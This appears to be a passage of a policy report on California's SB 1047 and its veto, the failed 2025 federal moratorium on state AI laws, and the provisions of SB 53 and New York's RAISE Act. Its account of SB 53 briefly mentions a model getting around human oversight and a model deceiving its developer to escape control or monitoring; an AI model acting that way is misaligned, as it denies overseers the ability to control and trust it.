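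SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue for damages, a court order or a civil penalty. The penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, ten times those in New York's later law.

### The August amendments

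Wiener made large concessions to his critics on August 15, the day the bill cleared the Assembly's appropriations committee. Calvin lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups that sponsored the bill.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, overseen by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
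| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements of compliance | Penalty of perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Civil penalties on developers | Possible before any harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent risk |
| Choice of safety tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release |
| Protocols and audit reports | Sent in full to the regulator | Published with redactions, with full copies for the attorney general on request |
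| Fine-tuning another company's model | No permanent cost threshold | No duties below $10 million of computing |

The change to civil penalties probably weakened the bill most. A developer that never wrote a safety protocol would have risked a court order, but no civil penalty until that failure caused harm or an imminent danger. The change from "assurance" to "care" also matters, because a developer can take every sensible precaution and still be unable to assure anyone that its model is safe. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some observers thought the amendments weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

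The amendments also made parts of the bill stricter. The public would now see the protocols and audit reports, and auditors would have to follow binding state rules instead of optional guidance.

### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on May 21, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted it the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. (Press releases from Wiener's office gave slightly different counts for the August votes.)

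Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, even though the bill had become milder. By August, technology companies and well-known Democrats in Congress had campaigned against it, so the 30 senators who still supported it knew much better how their vote might hurt them politically. Their votes are therefore stronger evidence of support than the 32 in May.

Thirty votes would also have been enough to override a veto in the 40-member Senate. The 80-member Assembly would have needed 54, six more than the bill had received. The legislature never held an override vote.

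### Who supported the bill

In California, outside groups that develop and promote a bill are called its sponsors. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, presents the bill as a way to write into law safety promises that the largest companies had already made.

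*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it required no licence. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the most cited researchers in AI. Elon Musk, who had his own AI company and had endorsed Donald Trump for president in July, wrote in a post reproduced by iSideWith that California should "probably" pass the bill.

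Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill than any other leading developer that wrote to the state. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the new version was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It liked the requirement to publish protocols because nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety tests. It also thought that linking liability to the quality of a protocol would give companies a reason to write good ones.

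Anthropic's reservations were mostly about enforcement. The attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred, and it was unclear how the state's guidance would affect the audits. Even so, Anthropic expected that AI could enable serious misuse in biology and cybersecurity within one to three years. It agreed that federal rules might be better in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

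### Who opposed it

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It supported his aim of making frontier models safe, but argued that weapons risks are a national security matter and that the relevant experts work for federal agencies. If states competed for those experts, it said, the country would be less able to manage the risks. OpenAI also warned that differing state laws would slow innovation and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. It was happy for states to regulate narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

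Other businesses opposed regulating models at all. NetChoice (2024) published a coalition letter that called the bill fundamentally flawed because it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal efforts. Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, favoured AI regulation but feared this bill would shut out people who build on open models, as its president explained in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024).

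Surprisingly, the bill's opponents included California Democrats in Congress. On August 15, eight of them, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, though they admitted that it was unusual for members of Congress to intervene in state legislation. Those three represented parts of Silicon Valley, so they had local as well as national reasons to worry about the industry. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement copied by Longterm Wiki.

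Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In an August 7 letter published by the committee's Democrats, she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, while discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people. She doubted the risk, whereas the other opponents mostly argued about who should regulate or how.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made a more detailed case to the Assembly's Speaker on August 19, arguing that the tests and standards the bill relied on were not yet mature. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, since a model released in another state would still reach California through the internet. They praised the whistleblower protections and the new public reporting. They wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean air rules against federal preemption,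 but thought states should defer to Congress on this subject. They added that the federal government would have to negotiate any international rules on AI.

### The federal rules that opponents preferred

The main federal AI policy at the time was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national security, to make developers report their training plans, their protection of model weights and their safety test results to the Commerce Department. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure California later used, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

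The order did not ban the release of dangerous models, require independent audits or create liability for harm. The Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which could test models only if their developers agreed. The institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on August 29, 2024, the day of the California legislature's final vote on SB 1047.

SB 1047 would have added to this system without contradicting it. The bill required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and it required California's own guidance to be at least consistent with it. It also would not have applied where federal law preempted it. The Chamber of Commerce's complaint about duplication applies fairly well to the bill's reporting requirements, but not to its audits or its ban on unreasonably risky releases, which had no federal equivalent.

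OpenAI's argument depended on Congress doing more. The company pointed to three bills it supported: one to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute, one to give researchers access to computing power, and one on AI education. None would have imposed duties comparable to SB 1047's, and none became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Anthropic's doubts about Congress proved justified. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Pelosi and other opponents of SB 1047 to pass national versions of the parts they had praised.

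### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) first objected to thresholds based on a model's cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the largest ones, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

The bill's text partly supports Newsom's objection. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold as cheaper models became more capable, but it could not have covered any model trained from scratch for less than $100 million. The bill would not have applied to a small model designed to work with viruses, however dangerous it was. Legislators could have fixed this by adding a lower threshold for biological models, as Biden had done. But the gap does not clearly justify having no rules for large models, which were the most likely to develop dangerous new abilities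 first. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he evidently did not consider this objection decisive.

He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This is a good criticism of a law on discrimination, where a model that sorts job applications matters more than one that writes poems. It is weaker for weapons, because a person who wants help making one could ask an ordinary chatbot. The bill's duties also covered only critical harm, so a developer would not have had to make every trivial use of its model safe in every respect.

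Newsom objected that the bill covered too few models and was too strict with those it covered. Wiener criticised the veto message for listing a range of objections, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Both of Newsom's objections can be true if a bill targets the wrong models, but addressing each would require a very different law. A law covering small models would reach many more companies, including the start-ups that opponents wanted to protect.

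Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. Lofgren and Eshoo had made a similar point about immature tests. SB 1047 dealt with this uncertainty by letting companies write and revise their own protocols, which is why Anthropic considered such rules flexible enough for a young field. Newsom praised the AI Safety Institute's evidence-based work, although the bill would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance. His demand for evidence is hard to apply to events that have never happened, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe to act. When he announced the veto, he asked a group of experts to help design better rules, and their report later influenced SB 53.

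Newsom made the economic argument less explicitly. He began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against restricting innovation. Unlike OpenAI, he didn't claim that the bill would drive these companies away, but he clearly had their interests in mind.

Newsom rejected the argument that states should leave AI regulation to Washington, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lofgren nevertheless welcomed the veto and repeated that AI safety was a federal matter (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California*, 2024).

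### Whether the veto denied the risk

In his veto message, Newsom acknowledged the risk, and his stated objection was to the bill's way of addressing it. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He openly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

But he gave up very little by writing this. A governor who cared nothing about catastrophic risk, and only wanted to please technology companies without looking careless, could have sent almost the same message. If, for illustration, a concerned governor who vetoed the bill would express concern with probability 0.95 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.80, the concerned governor is only about 1.2 times as likely to express it. Newsom also signed 17 other AI bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted by Roll Call, but these covered subjects such as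 deepfakes, labelling and data transparency, so they are little evidence of his views on mass casualties.

His rejection of the federal argument is better evidence. He invited the legislature to try again, which would have made a second veto harder to explain. Had he agreed with OpenAI and Lofgren that regulating frontier models was a federal matter, he would have had a reason to veto every later bill as well. Signing SB 53 confirmed that he would accept some regulation of catastrophic risk, though its lighter duties also made it easier for him to sign. On the whole, the evidence suggests that he took the risk somewhat seriously but was unwilling to impose SB 1047's duties on his state's most valuable industry.

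### What an observer could learn in 2024

Foreign officials needed to assess California's legislature and governor separately. An official who looked only at the bill's failure might have concluded that the state did not care about the issue, but legislators had voted for a binding law by large majorities, against the wishes of major employers and some of the most powerful people in their own party. Wiener took a greater risk than most, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, which he represented.

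These votes may overstate how much legislators supported the bill. Some may have expected a veto, which would have let them support a popular cause without living with the results. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, claimed that public polls showed overwhelming support, and legislators who believed this may have thought voting yes was safer than voting no.

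Still, the legislators who voted for SB 1047 could not have been trying to defy a hostile president, because the president in August 2024 was a Democrat with his own AI safety policy. In this respect, their votes are clearer evidence of concern about AI than similar votes would be after 2025.

The federal government was also sending a fairly consistent message abroad. By the time of the vote, the Biden administration had joined the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the Seoul Declaration, all of which concerned international cooperation on AI. Foreign governments that wanted to discuss catastrophic risk could talk to Washington, and Newsom's veto did little to change that. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom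 Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). That seems right about the rules developers would have had to follow, but less so about what other countries could infer from American policy.

An attentive official would have worried more about how long the federal position would last. Congress had not written Biden's order into law, so the next president could cancel it without Congress. The Republican Party had promised to do so in its July 2024 platform, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. By contrast, repealing SB 1047 would have required a new act of California's legislature.

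## 2025: Congress tries to stop state AI laws and fails twice

With Biden's order gone, no federal rule required frontier developers to report their safety tests, but some states were preparing their own rules. Senator Wiener was working on SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, and New York's legislators were considering the RAISE Act. In May, House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing such laws.

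### The ban in the House budget bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the proposal on May 11, according to Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Republicans put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill that contained much of President Trump's domestic agenda. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

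Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, where they held 53 of the 100 seats. A procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. The House therefore attached the ban to $500 million for new AI systems at the Commerce Department. Republican Senator John Cornyn still doubted the ban would survive, telling reporters it sounded like "a policy change", according to MarketBeat.

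The House text, which appears in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models". States could still have passed AI laws, but they would have had little reason to pass laws they couldn't enforce. The text also covered "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to include any software whose data analysis produces a score that influences a human decision.

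One exception preserved any provision that carried a criminal penalty. Another preserved laws that made it easier to deploy AI, as long as they placed no special demands on its design, documentation or liability. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that general laws, such as those against deceptive business practices, could still apply to AI. The House text supports that only weakly, because the second exception covered only laws whose main purpose was to promote AI. A general fraud law would have survived only if a court decided that it did not regulate AI.

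*Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) lists the laws that Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought states could no longer enforce under the moratorium. They include Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, Utah's requirement that businesses disclose their use of chatbots, parts of privacy laws in 17 states, civil laws on political deepfakes, and limits on how state agencies use AI.

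The ban would also have applied to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both require developers to write safety documents and are enforced through civil penalties. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, while the Senate was still debating the ban. But no state had yet enacted a law on catastrophic risk, so the debate was mostly about other subjects. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) tested the ban against enacted laws in five areas: consumer protection, government use of AI, children's online safety, transparency by developers and users of AI, and harms from generated content.

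### Why the Senate tied the ban to broadband

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, released a new version of the ban on June 5. To meet the Byrd rule, he linked it to BEAD, the federal broadband grant program. States that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million of new money, according to Axios (2025). But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the text imposed the ban separately from the funding, so it would bind even states that didn't want the money. Cruz also dropped the exception for criminal laws.

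The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted the provision in late June after the committee specified that the provision would not put conditions on all $42 billion of existing BEAD money. Cruz then published a revised text and said it restricted only states that took a share of the new $500 million. Cantwell replied that the revised text still held the full $42 billion "hostage", The Sun reported.

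Their disagreement arose because Congress had created BEAD in 2021, but the states had not yet committed their grants to the companies that would build the networks. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, the federal agency in charge could cancel Utah's $317 million grant and offer it again on the condition that the state stop regulating AI. If Utah refused, the money could go only to states that had accepted that condition. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, thought this problem remained in the text on June 30, the day before the vote.

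Using broadband money helped Cruz with the parliamentarian, but it hurt him with his own party because senators from rural states now had to consider the risk to their internet grants, even if they had no view on AI.

### Who lobbied on each side

The ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also supported it. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) notes that large AI companies had already asked for federal preemption when the White House collected comments for its AI Action Plan.

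Opponents were far more numerous and came from both parties. In May, 40 state attorneys general, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia, called the ban "irresponsible", according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* reported that 260 state lawmakers opposed it. More than 130 organisations signed a joint statement against it. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, which rarely agree, both opposed the ban.

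Seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders on June 27 to remove it. There were 27 Republican governors at the time, so almost two-thirds of them had publicly opposed part of the president's most important bill. They praised the rest of it to limit the political damage, but objected that the ban would suspend state protections while everyone waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress". Their examples included protections against sexually explicit AI images and the use of people's likenesses without consent. They expected AI to change American life in "profound and fundamental ways", but did not mention mass casualties or loss of control.

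### The compromise that lasted a day

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which gives people rights over their voices, including AI imitations of them. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years. Their text exempted "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child safety, sexual abuse material and rights of publicity, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

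That condition probably defeated the purpose. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden on AI disproportionate. They also thought companies could sue to block state laws without waiting for the federal government. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, disagreed and told *Reason* that the new wording would make Blackburn's laws safer. Even if he was right, the states would have had to win that argument in court for each law.

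Blackburn abandoned the deal late on Monday and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban. Cruz withdrew the compromise and said that China, Governor Newsom and "radical left-wing groups" were among those who hated the moratorium, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, but he did not mention the Republican governors. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban. It passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50 later that day.

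### What 99–1 measured

Far fewer senators opposed the ban than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike it. The only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the whole tax bill and had just announced his retirement.

Removing the ban required 51 votes. All 47 Democrats and allied independents voted to remove it, so only four Republicans had to join them. Once Blackburn had changed sides and Cruz had given up, senators who liked the ban could no longer save it, and voting to keep it would have let future opponents accuse them of protecting technology companies from parents. The result could therefore have been 99 to 1 even if only 51 senators truly opposed the ban. Cruz acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

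The fight was probably close. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the five-year version had momentum until Blackburn withdrew. Alvarez, who opposed the ban, also warned against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition. She blamed the ban's failure on poor drafting and the constraints of reconciliation.

Republican leaders also did not yet have the 50 votes they needed to pass the whole bill, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the Senate's version would have to return to the House. CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) reported that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the House version, threatened to oppose the bill if the ban stayed in. Her threat was serious because the House had passed its version by one vote. Republicans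 could therefore vote to strike the ban to save the tax cuts, whatever they thought of state AI laws.

But Republicans were united on almost everything else. The Senate had taken at least 45 votes during that session, and Blackburn's was the only amendment it had adopted by then, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The ten-year ban had evidently lost its majority. The five-year version might have passed if Blackburn had kept supporting it.

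Opponents' stated reasons are more useful to a foreign observer than the vote total. Blackburn wrote that the ban could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Republican Senator Rand Paul objected to federal overreach. Other Republicans valued their own states' AI laws or worried about broadband grants, according to Axios (2025).

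None of the three senators gave catastrophic risk as a reason. Some of the other 96 who voted to strike the ban may have worried about it, but a roll call doesn't record motives. Senators who did worry also had a tactical reason to talk about children instead, because that argument was more likely to win over Republicans. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had wanted Congress to adopt parts of SB 1047, attacked the compromise for endangering child safety laws and the ELVIS Act. Silence about catastrophic risk is therefore only weak evidence that senators were indifferent to it. The vote is better evidence that Congress was unwilling to leave children, musicians and consumers without state protection. It also left California and New York free to finish their frontier laws.

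### The argument for one national rule

Supporters of preemption had a better case than the vote suggests. A company that sells AI across the country may have to follow 50 sets of definitions, deadlines and reporting forms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned of a patchwork of more than 1,000 state AI laws, though most were only bills. Reason put the number of laws already in force at nearly 100, which is still a lot for a small company to study.

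The best-known estimate of what state AI laws cost comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In November 2025, its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Wagener assumed that businesses would then adopt AI faster and become more productive, which would generate about $561 billion of the total as extra tax revenue. If preemption produced only half as much extra revenue, the total would fall to about $320 billion.

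The estimate has other weaknesses as an argument for preemption. It relies on CCIA's own assumptions, and CCIA's members would benefit from the policy. It also measures effects on the federal budget, which reflect little of what state laws are meant to achieve. A family that avoids a deepfake scam is better off even if it pays no more tax. The total also doesn't isolate the cost of frontier safety laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and very few of these concerned frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their heaviest duties on large developers, which can afford lawyers.

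Small AI companies have also complained about conflicting state laws. Alvarez accepts that their concerns may have some basis, but she thinks the largest companies would gain at least as much from preemption, because it would reduce scrutiny of their products. A law that exempted small companies would address those companies' complaint without giving the largest developers what they wanted.

Supporters also argued that state rules could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Cruz's committee warned that states were "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation". Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute later made a similar argument about global competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). On this view, even modest delays matter because a rival that gets ahead could use better AI to build still better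 AI.

California House Democrats (2025) replied that safeguards help the industry by making customers trust its products. The Republican governors agreed with Cruz about the contest with China but refused to sacrifice Americans' health and safety to win it. The strength of the competition argument depends on what the law requires. A state that made developers wait months for a licence could slow them down a lot. Publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents takes some staff time, which costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

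The most persuasive argument for a national rule is that developers cannot easily build a separate model for each state, so California's rules can change a product that people use in Ohio. One supporter said in the report carried by MarketBeat that "AI doesn’t understand state borders". Ohioans cannot vote for California's legislators, but Congress represents both states and has power over interstate commerce.

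Alvarez replies that the moratorium contained no national rule. Supporters compared it to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access, but that law dealt with a single, well-defined activity. The moratorium would have suspended state laws on subjects from hiring to elections without replacing them with any federal protection.

A pause might have given Congress time to write a federal law, but it would have removed much of the pressure to do so. Companies that no longer faced state laws would have had little reason to accept federal duties in exchange for preemption. Alvarez points out that large technology companies had opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules. But Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep adopting different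 laws.

The case for a national rule is therefore strongest for frontier models and much weaker for a state's own use of AI or for deepfakes of local candidates. Cruz's ban covered all of these, and it failed largely because it would have blocked the laws that least needed to be uniform. A bill limited to frontier developers would have given opponents much less to attack, though it would still have needed a federal standard to justify overriding state laws.

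### The second attempt, through the defence bill

After the July vote, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that supporters would need either another budget bill or a compromise with Democrats, and considered a compromise particularly unlikely. In September a House member introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium, but AIP's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors for it. Cruz also published a framework for federal AI law that month and promised to bring the moratorium back.

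House Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members sometimes accept a provision they dislike rather than block the bill. News of the plan appeared on November 17, 2025. President Trump endorsed preemption the next day, claiming that excessive state regulation threatened AI investment.

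This time supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate, because the defence bill did not qualify for reconciliation. Even if all 53 Republicans had agreed, they would have needed at least seven Democrats. Senators Markey and Warren told fellow Democrats that they had "direct control" over the outcome and urged them to oppose any defence bill that contained the moratorium. Democrats had little reason to help, since the proposal would have suspended their states' laws and Republicans had not offered an agreed federal standard in return.

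Republicans were still divided. Governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, who had signed the June letter, criticised the new plan, according to Raga Justin of Bloomberg Government. So did Florida's Ron DeSantis, who had not signed the letter. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress on November 25 opposing a ban on state AI laws, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

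In early December, House leaders left the provision out of the defence bill. The Senate never voted on it, so there is no count to compare with the earlier 99–1 vote. The second failure is still clearer evidence of how little support preemption had, because its backers could not assemble the votes even though the president had publicly endorsed it and Congress was almost certain to pass the defence bill. Later that month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.

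## September to December 2025: SB 53 and the RAISE Act become law

With the moratorium defeated, Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. California's lighter approach came largely from the experts Newsom had turned to when he announced the veto. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19.

### The expert report behind SB 53

Newsom chose three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on June 17, 2025. The report took no position on any bill but set out eight principles for future laws.

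Newsom's veto message had asked for rules based on evidence, and the experts responded with a broad definition of evidence. They included computer simulations, adversarial tests of models and the history of other technologies, as well as past harms to people. Under this definition, a state does not have to wait for a catastrophe to act. The experts thought that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, though they acknowledged disagreement about how likely this is.

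They called their approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies would publish information about their models and outsiders would be able to check it. SB 53 closely follows the part about publishing information. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) repeat several of the eight principles almost word for word. The experts recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events, and the law contains all three. They also wanted the state to be able to revise its thresholds as technology changes, and SB 53 requires a yearly review.

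The law does much less about verification. The experts' sixth principle listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments. That sentence appears in SB 53's findings without third-party evaluations. A large developer must explain its approach to using outside evaluators and disclose how much they were involved in assessing each new model, but the law sets no minimum for their involvement. It also does not give outside researchers who test models the legal protection the experts proposed.

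The three leaders nevertheless welcomed the law, saying that it moved the state toward their principles (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

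The main duty falls on large frontier developers, each of which must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what precautions it then takes, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, such as a model getting around human oversight. The company chooses its own danger thresholds and precautions. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

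A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They can put this information in a system card, the technical document that leading developers usually publish with a new model. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

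Developers often use a powerful model themselves before they release it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, and the state could learn from them about a danger posed by a model the public has never seen.

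A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
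- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can give the state a warning before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and kept them for a year without hurting anyone, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft during that time, although SB 1047 would have.

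The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the warning probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, send monthly updates to those who do, and inform directors every quarter. Unlike those in SB 1047, these rules do not cover contractors or unpaid advisers.

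The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The same penalty applies to materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Smaller frontier developers share some of these duties but face no civil penalty under SB 53 for breaking them.

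### How SB 53 makes room for federal rules

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of California's, as long as it is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard would not have to file separate reports with the state, but if it broke that standard, it would also break California law. The office can accept non-binding federal guidance as well as legislation, so a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable against a developer that chose to follow it.

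This arrangement covers only incident reporting. A company would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under California law, unless Congress preempted those duties. The Department of Technology must also recommend federal definitions of frontier models and developers when they fit the law's purposes. California's legislators were therefore willing to defer to a federal system if it was at least roughly as demanding as their own.

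SB 53 addresses part of the industry's complaint about conflicting rules by barring California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The bill New York passed in June

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, led the effort, and the Senate sponsors included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. The version the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53.

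Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not have deployed a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a serious crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

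The bill defined deployment to include use inside the company, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by letting only its own staff use a dangerous model.

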